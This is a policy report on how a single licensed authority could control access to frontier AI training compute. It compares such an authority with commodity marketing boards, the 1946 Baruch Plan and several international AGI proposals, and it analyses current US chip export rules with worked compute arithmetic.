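# Single licensed bodies controlling access to frontier training compute: design features and failure modes

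## What a single licensed body for training compute would control

The largest AI models are trained in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Very few companies can design or manufacture those chips, and governments have started to take advantage of this by subsidising computing power at home and restricting exports of it to rivals. A more drastic option would be to have one licensed body control access to the chips, so that no training run above a set size could go ahead without its consent. No such body exists, but this report calls it a compute authority.

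Similar bodies have controlled trade in other goods. For much of the twentieth century, farmers in several countries could export their wheat or cocoa only through a single board, and one selling organisation handled most of the world's rough diamonds. Such an organisation is called a *single-channel body*, or single desk. It has the sole right, in law or in practice, to sell, buy or release a good in a given market. How far the record of these bodies applies to computing power depends on what exactly a compute authority would control, and describing that requires some units of measurement.

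### Counting operations

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip or cluster of chips works. Policy documents set limits in both units.

The total matters because models tend to improve fairly predictably as developers use more compute to train them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training compute for notable systems doubled roughly every six months, or grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. A *frontier training run* is one near the largest scale yet attempted.

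US export controls have a further measure, *total processing performance* or TPP, for the capacity of a chip. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives the recipe: multiply the listed processing speed by the length in bits of each operation, and leave out any gain from sparsity (a trick by which a chip skips over zeros). With the speed in trillions of operations per second:

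TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The sum over all the chips in an export item is its *aggregate TPP*, according to the text of the regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces.

The usual yardstick is the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022 and that, according to the Institute for Progress, still helps to power some of the largest American AI data centres. Its TPP can be calculated from two descriptions of what is evidently the same export limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, allowed exporters to ship up to 26,900,000 TPP a year to a single recipient under its *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), since withdrawn. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the licence-free allowance as 1,700 H100s. Dividing the first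 figure by the second gives about 15,824 TPP per chip. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) supports this figure, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s, or about 15,800 TPP each.

A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese and certain other foreign companies when the level of computing access exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). What could somebody train with 12,000,000 TPP?

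1. In chips: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s. (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate of about 750.)
2. In peak speed, at 16 bits per operation: 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
3. In working speed: chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If 40% of the peak goes into useful work, the cluster runs at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
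4. Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP: 10²⁴ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 million seconds, or about 39 days.
5. Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP: a hundred times as long, or about ten and a half years.

The same sums for Rhodium Group's 50,000 chips give a sense of how much the size of the cluster matters.

| Total for the run | 758 H100s (12 million TPP) | 50,000 H100s (790 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 39 days | 14 hours |
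| 10²⁵ FLOP | just over a year | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10.5 years | 59 days |

The 40% utilisation rate is an assumption. At 30% the smaller cluster needs 51 days for 10²⁴ FLOP, and at 50% it needs 31. The number format makes a bigger difference. A chip that runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones has the same TPP in both formats, but a developer who can train entirely in 8 bits finishes the same number of operations in half the time. Sastry and colleagues observe that developers increasingly train at lower precision. Converting between a TPP limit and a FLOP limit therefore requires assuming a running time, a utilisation rate and a number format.

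### From chip designer to model developer

An AI chip passes through several companies before it is used to train a model. The designer is mostly Nvidia, whose share of data-centre graphics processors Sastry and colleagues put at over 90%, using figures from 2021 to 2023. A fabricator then manufactures the chip. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists that does not represent the UN's views, attributes approximately 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips to TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. Another firm often packages and tests the chips, and a seller then supplies them to whoever will run them in a data centre.

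That last party is often a cloud provider, which rents out its chips by the hour or under long contracts. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) defines a *compute provider* as any company that makes computing power available for AI, including one that supplies only itself. This wide definition makes sense because some AI developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with a large cloud company, so a rule that applied only to outside customers would miss some of the biggest users. Under the paper's scheme, a developer could not escape oversight by classifying its training as internal use.

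A second complication is that the chips used to train frontier models also run them for users, which engineers call inference. Inference takes the larger share of the hardware's use. Estimates that Sastry and colleagues collected, mostly from around 2021, put it at 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use and, according to Nvidia, 80 to 90% of the machine-learning workload. A body with authority over training compute alone would therefore have to distinguish training from other uses, or else control all the hardware, which would be a much larger job.

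### Why compute is easier to govern than data or ideas

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that distinguish compute from the other inputs to AI. Five of the paper's nineteen authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation.

Compute is *detectable* at large scale. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before networking and cooling, and buildings that can supply that much power are conspicuous. The paper cites an estimate that only around 140 data centres worldwide were above 100 megawatts in 2023. By the same arithmetic, the 758 chips in the example need about one megawatt, so satellite images are unlikely to reveal them. Finding a building also doesn't show what runs inside it, since most large data centres do mainly non-AI work.

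Compute is also *excludable*. Whoever possesses a chip can keep others off it, if only by unplugging it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. A published algorithm, by contrast, is easy for anyone to copy. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed for this reason.

The worked example was possible because compute is *quantifiable*. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a research team's talent. From the hardware, the inspector can work out whether a cluster could carry out a run of a given size in a given time. Measuring how much compute a finished run used is a separate task, and according to the paper, methods for it are not fully standardised.

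Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*, as the market shares of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML indicate, and new entrants need years and billions of dollars. This is the least permanent of the four properties. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States have looked into ways of opening these markets up, and if they succeed, control from the top of the chain will become less feasible.

In the paper's comparison, compute rates "high" on all four criteria, while data, algorithms and talent do not. These ratings are subjective but reasonable. They support governing AI through compute, but they don't show that a single body should do it, since five regulators could detect a data centre as easily as one could.

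### Four powers that come apart

A single licensed body can have up to four powers over a good. It can admit or refuse users, decide how much each user gets and when, set the price, and enforce terms that bind users after delivery.

Existing export rules show how separable these are. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China eligible for case-by-case approval. Its admission test requires that the end user not fall under existing prohibitions. Its quantity limit caps total shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount that has gone to customers in the United States. Its terms require the buyer to screen its own remote customers and an independent American laboratory to check the chips before they leave. None of the conditions in the rule's preamble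 sets a price.

A regulator can also set a quota while hardly choosing among users. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Washington never enforced and has since rescinded, capped a large middle group of countries at 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027. It did not specify which importers within a country would get the chips. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a client note from the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, noted that companies without special status were now racing one another for their country's quota. A compute authority that controlled quantity would have to choose among applicants itself or supply them first come, first served.

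License terms about the size of a training run are fairly easy to police from outside, unlike terms about its content, because enforcement depends heavily on what the enforcer can see. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers could already tell from billing records and basic technical data whether a job is likely to be a large training run and how much compute it has used. The same data would not show which texts the developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test. To check those, the provider would need access to the customer's code and data, or cryptographic and hardware techniques that still require development.

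### An analogy, and its limits

Marketing boards are best known for controlling prices, a power missing from the rules above, so the comparison with them needs care. Searches found no published proposal to model the control of AI compute on a marketing board or a single export desk, but they were not exhaustive. In the nearest comparisons found, Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to uranium, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed liken the Diffusion Rule to the Allied rationing system in the First World War. Any lesson from wheat, cocoa or diamonds for a compute authority is therefore an inference from another industry, untested in the AI proposals found.

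The inference could fail in two obvious ways. Farm boards gathered the output of many small producers, often to get them a better price, while the makers of AI chips are few and need no help with bargaining. Wheat is also used up when someone eats it, whereas a chip keeps producing compute for years after it is sold, for its first owner or someone else, so controlling sales is not enough to control use.

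### Permit office, seller or operator

How much the durability of chips matters depends on which of three forms the authority takes.

The authority could be the *sole issuer of permits*. Private companies would still make, sell and rent out chips, but a developer would need the authority's permission before a large training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a similar arrangement, in which a developer notifies its government or a designated international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider checks the notification before granting access to large-scale resources. The board adds that this could grow into a licensing system. As the sole issuer, the authority would decide who gets access and on what terms. It could limit the quantity of compute through the number and size of its permits, but it would not directly control prices. It would also own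 no compute, so the system would depend on providers refusing to supply unlicensed users, including providers that supply only themselves.

As *sole seller or lessor*, the authority would buy the chips, or the right to their output, and pass them on. This form is closest to a marketing board, and unlike a permit office, the authority could set the price directly. In practice, whoever possesses a chip can exclude others from using it, so once the authority has sold and shipped one, the buyer decides who uses it. If the authority leases the chip instead, it keeps the title and can demand the chip back, but while the hardware is in the customer's building, it must rely on inspections or the courts to get it.

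The *sole operator of the machines* would keep them in its own data centres, where developers would submit their training jobs, and it could stop a run by cutting off access. The UN board mentions neutral data centres, which rival parties would jointly build and physically secure, as a trustworthy place for sensitive computation. It offers them as a means of verification and does not suggest moving all frontier training there. A sole operator would have the most control over quantity and terms, and over price if it charged for access. It would also have custody of every frontier developer's code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), unless confidential computing, which shields a customer's data from the hardware's owner, became good enough to keep them hidden. The operator would also have to build and power all the data centres. At the rate of the H100 systems above,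 50,000 chips would draw about 64 megawatts before networking and cooling.

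## The case for one exclusive authority

People who want a single authority over frontier training mostly start from a worry about racing. Testing a model thoroughly takes time, and so does finding a safer design, so a developer who takes the trouble may lose to one who doesn't. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, call this cost a "safety tax" and expect competition to favour unsafe systems. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

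Neither a developer nor a government can fix the problem alone, because while others are free to train, stopping mostly changes who reaches superintelligence first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next contender might need a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

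Licensing by several bodies doesn't help much if a developer can choose among them. Suppose that five regulators each mistakenly approve a dangerous run 2% of the time, independently of one another, and that a developer refused by one can apply to the next. The chance that at least one approves the run is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, nearly five times the error rate of a single regulator. If one regulator approves everything to attract business, refusals by the other four have no effect. These numbers are hypothetical, but regulators could plausibly have that incentive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects governments to want assurance that other states aren't undercutting their standards.

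If a single authority becomes lax, it is lax for everyone, and there is no second regulator to catch what it misses. Supporters of an exclusive authority therefore have to believe that keeping one body strict is easier than keeping several strict.

A monopoly would also let the leading developer slow down without losing its lead. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) argues that if AI systems start to speed up AI research, even a pause of a few months could be "hugely valuable". Only a developer without close rivals is likely to take one. Forethought, a research group, describes the paper as closer to work in progress than its usual publications.

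### Baruch's atomic authority

The argument from inspection goes back to 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A group of advisers was working out for the State Department how the world might control them. They first tried to design a system of inspections, but unanimously gave up on inspection as the main safeguard, according to their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

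Inspection would be difficult because producing atomic energy for peaceful purposes and for bombs involves much the same steps. An inspector who finds a plant has to work out what its owners intend to do with it. The report cites an estimate that guarding a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, against diversion would take 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and the advisers doubted that anyone good enough for the job would want it. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and they can't search intelligently for a factory if they have never heard of its working principle.

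The advisers proposed giving the dangerous work to one international body. Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June, in the speech now known as *The Baruch Plan* (1946). His Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissionable material, and own what those plants produced. Only the Authority could study atomic explosives. It would license countries and their citizens to carry out safer activities, such as running research reactors and producing some power, and would lease or otherwise supply them with material it had treated to make it harder to use in a bomb.

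An exclusive authority makes inspection much simpler. Baruch reasoned that if nobody else may lawfully do the dangerous work, anyone visibly doing it gives off "an unambiguous danger signal", and the inspector no longer has to guess at motives.

That reasoning applies only partly to computing. A large data centre may be used for things other than training, so its existence alone isn't a danger signal. The monopoly was supposed to remove the need to find out what a facility is being used for, but an authority with a monopoly on training alone would still have to find this out before it could raise the alarm.

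Another 1946 argument fits AI better. The advisers thought that the controlling body must know the technology at least as well as the people it controls, and Baruch wanted his Authority to lead the world in atomic research for that reason. A permit office that trains no models would have to rely on developers to tell it what has become possible.

### Four designs for AI

Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal is the closest to Baruch's. Their consortium, MAGIC, would be a highly secure facility belonging to a group of states, and the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train advanced AI. Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want nobody to train it for now. Their draft treaty would halt, possibly for decades, progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task.

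Belfield describes institutions that governments could build up gradually. National regulators would assess frontier training runs before they start, and an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would align their standards and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. Finally, the United States, its allies and private companies could train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. Forethought proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite system in the 1960s.

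| Proposal | Who may do the largest training runs | Threshold | Who has the machines | Who decides | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Baruch Plan* (atomic energy) | The Authority alone does dangerous work | A line open to revision, with no number | The Authority | No veto to protect violators | Penalties for unlicensed work |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | MAGIC alone | 10²⁴ FLOP | MAGIC, for its own facility | No voting rule | No AI chips or chip-making equipment |
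| Scher and colleagues | Nobody; smaller runs need a permit | Permit above 10²², ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Present owners, in monitored sites | The US and China, by consensus | No AI chips; sanctions, then possibly force |
| Belfield | Companies with national approval, or the Allied partnership | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, to rise over time | Companies, or the partnership's secure sites | National regulators; the US leads the partnership | No imports of advanced chips |
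| Forethought | The project's contractors, and others with its approval | 10²⁷ FLOP, adjustable | The project, with half its computing power in the US | Votes by equity, 52% for the US | Benefits if they hold back, no AI trade if they don't |

The proposals differ most in whether the body trains models itself or only allows others to. MAGIC would train its own, starting at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. It would look for designs that it could prove safe and stop if it found none. Forethought's project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would speed AI up, even though Forethought values the power to slow down. Forethought accepts this because a bigger lead gives the project more room to stop later.

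The MIRI treaty would provide only for approving training runs. Before a run between its two compute limits could start, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and approve it in writing. Belfield's agency would have even less power, since national regulators would still approve runs and the agency would check that those regulators followed common standards. The partnership would do the training.

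None of the four would buy and resell compute as a marketing board does with grain, but two have features that come close. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC could run a "compute bank", which would provide computing power remotely and monitor its use. The MIRI draft leaves chips in private ownership but requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and prior approval from the treaty's technical body. That body would control transfers of AI chips without buying or selling them itself.

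### Where to set the limit

MIRI's proposed limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, and Forethought's is a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so MIRI's ban would apply well below the frontier. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100 chips, assuming 40% utilisation at 16-bit precision, so Forethought's rule would bind only the very largest developers.

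The limits may also move in opposite directions. Belfield expects the limit to rise so that it keeps catching only a handful of frontier systems. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower theirs because developers keep getting the same ability from less compute. A rising limit makes sense if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but the limit has to fall if the danger lies in a certain level of ability.

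The compute threshold for permits might have to fall quickly. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permit under their treaty, would match what a 10²⁴ run can do today in a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea. Without this restriction, they warn, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it isn't clear that anybody could monitor them.

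The MIRI treaty would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into declared sites within 120 days. Anyone could keep a smaller cluster unmonitored, so whether the limit is low enough depends on how much someone could do with about 16 chips.

1. Peak speed at 16 bits: 16 × 989 trillion ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
2. Working speed at 40% utilisation: about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
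3. Time to reach the permit limit of 10²² FLOP: about 18 days.
4. Time to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP: about five years.

Scher and colleagues give around one week for the third step, which is consistent with full utilisation at 16 bits or half utilisation at 8 bits. On either figure, the limit on cluster size helps enforce the ban well but the permit requirement rather poorly. An owner could cross the permit limit within weeks on uninspected hardware, and the authority would learn of it only through informants, sales records or chance. The cluster limit is much tighter than anything in current export policy. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence starting at 12 million TPP, which is 47 times the cluster limit.

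### Who would vote

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the most detailed voting scheme, that of the satellite organization Intelsat. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964, with votes in proportion to each member's expected use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Important decisions required its votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but couldn't block it permanently. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

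Intelsat's members had agreed from the start to renegotiate its terms. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, reduced American dominance by capping the American vote at 40% and moving management away from COMSAT, the private company that the US government had created to run the system. Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade, before regional systems and then fibre-optic cables took some of its business. It became a private company in 2001.

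Forethought's 2026 plan gives votes to investors instead of users. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the rest would be for sale. The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine), so the United States could block any of them.

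The founders together hold 67% of the equity, barely over two-thirds, so a two-thirds vote needs nearly all of their equity unless other countries vote with them. Companies could buy some of the 23% for sale but would get no votes, and Forethought leaves open whether their shares would still count in the total. If they didn't, and companies bought all 23%, the United States would have 52 of 77 voting points, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds alone. The founders' consent would then be the only check left, and the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits it. Forethought also proposes physical safeguards against an American takeover. All the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. These safeguards would matter a great deal because much of the opposition to a single authority comes from fear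 of concentrated power.

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China equal power. The two countries would make up the initial Executive Council, which acts only by consensus, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's director could tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. This is a serious weakness for a limit that may need to fall every year. The council also approves surprise inspections, and that article alone would let either country block an inspection of itself. To address this, the draft would have both countries keep watching each other through satellites and their own intelligence services.

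Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto its own punishment. An authority that can punish its strongest members is more credible, but those members have less reason to create it.

### Whether the great powers would join

The obvious objection to an exclusive authority is that states failed to agree on one in 1946. Days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet counter-proposal to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith 1946). Baruch wanted a working system of control before the United States gave up its bombs. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, saw this as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In December, ten members of the commission voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet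 veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's files, points out that Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945 to build an atomic bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman wouldn't either.

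Scher and colleagues concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign their treaty. They think both would sign if their leaders understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough, and they propose starting with less demanding steps such as transparency measures. Once both had joined, offers of security and access to AI infrastructure would bring in most other countries, and sanctions could pressure the rest. The treaty has an advantage over Baruch's plan because both powers already train advanced models, so neither would have to accept the other's monopoly. But the United States would be giving up a lead, as Scher and colleagues admit, and their whole case that the two would sign depends on persuading governments of a risk that experts still dispute.

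Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside but sketch a possible route. The United States and a few other countries would first impose national bans on large runs, which would then lead to a treaty. Countries would join for a share of what MAGIC discovers, beginning with scientific and medical results that cost almost nothing to share with one more country. That is a good offer for a state with no prospect of building advanced AI, but a country that already leads would gain much less from it.

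Belfield proposes access to chips as the incentive for countries to accept inspections. The AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Only one to three companies handle many of the steps in making AI chips, while each controlled nuclear item has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Countries that import chips would therefore have a strong reason to accept inspections. A country that could make its own would have less reason to, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the last phase of the partnership.

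Critics of an "IAEA for AI" argue that governments don't agree on the danger and that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield replies that independent tests of new models will supply evidence about the danger, and that training, unlike the finished model, needs a lot of visible equipment. The IAEA also started small, with its first safeguards covering only research reactors and small power reactors, and 178 of the UN's 193 member states now belong to it.

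Forethought proposes starting without China, which could join later. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. The United States would benefit from shared costs, foreign talent, priority access to chips and a controlling vote. If it preferred to go alone, its partners could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment or supply it to China instead. Countries that stayed out but trained nothing above the limit would still receive some equity, access to models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI against their sovereignty.

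This is probably the easiest of the four for an American government to accept, and satellites offer some precedent. In Forethought's account, the United States could have built its satellite system alone but chose to work with partners because it wanted influence in the Cold War and didn't want AT&T to own the network. The military stakes are higher in AI, however, and governments have been much less involved in developing it. The 2025 report takes no position on whether a joint AGI project is a good idea. The 2026 plan makes American support more likely but Chinese participation less likely, and Forethought lists racing or conflict as a possible result. If China stayed out and kept training, the project would have a monopoly only among friendly countries, and the original argument about racing would apply to the two blocs.

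Governments could also start with something far more modest. The September and October 2026 calls for an international AI body found for this report concern standards, verification and incident reporting. They resemble Belfield's agency without the chip agreement behind it, and none would let the body release or withhold compute.

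## The case for a government export gate over private sellers

The US Bureau of Industry and Security decides which foreign buyers may receive advanced chips, while Nvidia and its competitors design the chips, find customers and set prices. The US government didn't need a treaty to set up the bureau. A compute authority could work the same way, leaving sales to private companies but controlling which buyers may receive the chips.

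The main attraction of an export gate is that much of it already exists. The government has a law to act under and officials who know how to process licences, and it doesn't have to learn how to buy, store or price hardware. The bureau has also written several rules for AI chips since January 2025, so an export gate has a track record, unlike the exclusive authorities others have proposed for AI.

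### How far the bureau's power reaches

The US government's power to control chip exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under it, a company may need a licence to export a chip, to send it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or to transfer it to someone else in the same country (an in-country transfer). TSMC makes most of the leading chips in Taiwan, but the *foreign direct product rule* extends US controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide to advanced chips. Since Nvidia alone has most of the market, a licence requirement on a handful of sellers covers most of the supply.

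The bureau can also act before a chip reaches any seller. Since November 2026, companies that fabricate or package certain advanced chips have needed a licence to deliver them anywhere in the world if the bureau hasn't approved or authorised the designer. Designers from some countries can't qualify as authorised. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, whose chip designers face immediate disruption unless they already have the bureau's approval. TSMC may need American permission to deliver a chip to the Israeli company that designed it.

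Still, the bureau is far from a single-channel body. A company in Texas can buy 100,000 chips from Nvidia and train whatever it likes without the bureau's approval, because nothing has been exported. American developers do much of their training in the United States, so an export office has no control over many of the runs that worry supporters of an exclusive authority. The bureau also bases its decisions mainly on who the buyer is, where it is headquartered and what it might do for a foreign military, and gives little weight to whether the planned model would be safe. To turn the bureau into a compute authority, Congress would have to give it power over domestic sales and grounds for refusing a friendly buyer.

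### Rationing by country

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to having the bureau allocate compute worldwide. It required a licence for advanced chips everywhere and sorted countries into three groups. The top group had 18 members, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, and Hughes Hubbard & Reed describe their access as practically unrestrained. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes had no access. The dozens of countries in the middle group, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, were subject to national caps.

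A data-centre operator could escape the national cap by becoming a *validated end user*, a company whose security and customers the bureau had checked. Universal status let an operator build in many countries, within limits on how it spread its computing power among them. National status, for companies from the middle group, gave each company more than six times its whole country's cap, or at least 300,000 H100s by the earlier conversion. Approval would therefore have mattered far more than a share of the cap.

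The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, also restricted exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. Without this restriction, a country that couldn't import the chips to train a model could import the finished model instead.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Nobody found out whether the caps would have held, or whether the bureau could have vetted operators quickly enough to avoid a bottleneck.

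### Taking a share of the sale

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China, in return for export licences. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there for a 25% share. The government arranged to collect that share through a tariff, which the importer pays when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for testing before they go on to China.

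These payments complicate the claim that a gate leaves prices to the market. A seller who wants to keep $100 from a sale must charge about $118 if the government takes 15% of revenue, and about $133 if it takes 25%. If competition prevents the seller from passing on the full amount, the seller earns less. A government that collects money on every approved sale also has a reason to approve more of them, which conflicts with the aim of blocking dangerous ones. The 15% deal was also legally doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications.

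In its January 2026 rule on the H200 and similar chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security set two limits on what could go to China under the new policy. The limits are 21,000 TPP per chip and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. The H200 qualifies, with about the same TPP as the H100, roughly 15,800, and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits. Using two measures makes some sense because a chip that is slow at arithmetic can still run large models well if its memory is fast.

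If Americans had bought a million H200s, the same rule's 50% cap would let Chinese customers buy up to 500,000, or a third of the combined total. But the cap compares sales of the same product, and American companies were moving on to newer chips that China couldn't buy at all, so the one-third limit on H200s is a poor guide to China's share of all computing power. The cap would also stop rising once Americans stopped buying H200s, even if the bureau had no new concern about China.

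### Bigger purchases, more conditions

A draft rule that circulated in March 2026 would have set review requirements for foreign purchases by size, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Small buyers would have had a light review, while the largest projects would have needed commitments from governments as well as companies. The administration later withdrew the draft. The idea still deserves attention because a gate that focuses on the largest clusters is closer to a system for licensing training runs than a gate that sorts buyers by country. It would also save officials a lot of work on small orders.

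The US government also wants foreign buyers to choose American AI. Under the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, groups of companies propose packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications. The Commerce Department selects some of them for diplomatic help and access to federal financing. The packages still have to comply with export controls, including licensing. But the same department both promotes the exports and decides whether to license them, and officials who have just helped to assemble a deal may find it harder to refuse a licence for its chips.

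### The rule of November 2026

The bureau's latest rule, released on 16 November 2026, covers compute that customers rent. Chinese companies could no longer lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there served this demand. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's former chief executive. The Vanguard USA connects that scandal to a customer named Megaspeed.

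The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when a supplier knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The requirement applies to access above 12 million aggregate TPP (about 758 H100s), the figure used in the earlier worked example.

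The bureau doesn't inspect every data centre itself. It makes the sellers ask the questions:

1. The supplier asks a foreign data centre who its customers are and who owns them, directly or indirectly.
2. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier must clear up the doubt before shipping.
3. If restricted companies will have access above the trigger, the supplier applies for a licence, and the bureau considers the application case by case.
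4. If the shipment needs no licence, the supplier warns the buyer in writing that a later change of customers could require one.
5. If the data centre later takes on enough restricted customers to cross the trigger, whoever holds or operates the hardware must apply, even if someone else imported it.

"Knowledge" under the rule includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers, for example, a customer in Singapore who rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company. A supplier may therefore need to know about its customer's customer, and perhaps the next one along the chain. This is a lot to expect of a company whose main interest is making the sale, but the threat of liability gives it a reason to find out.

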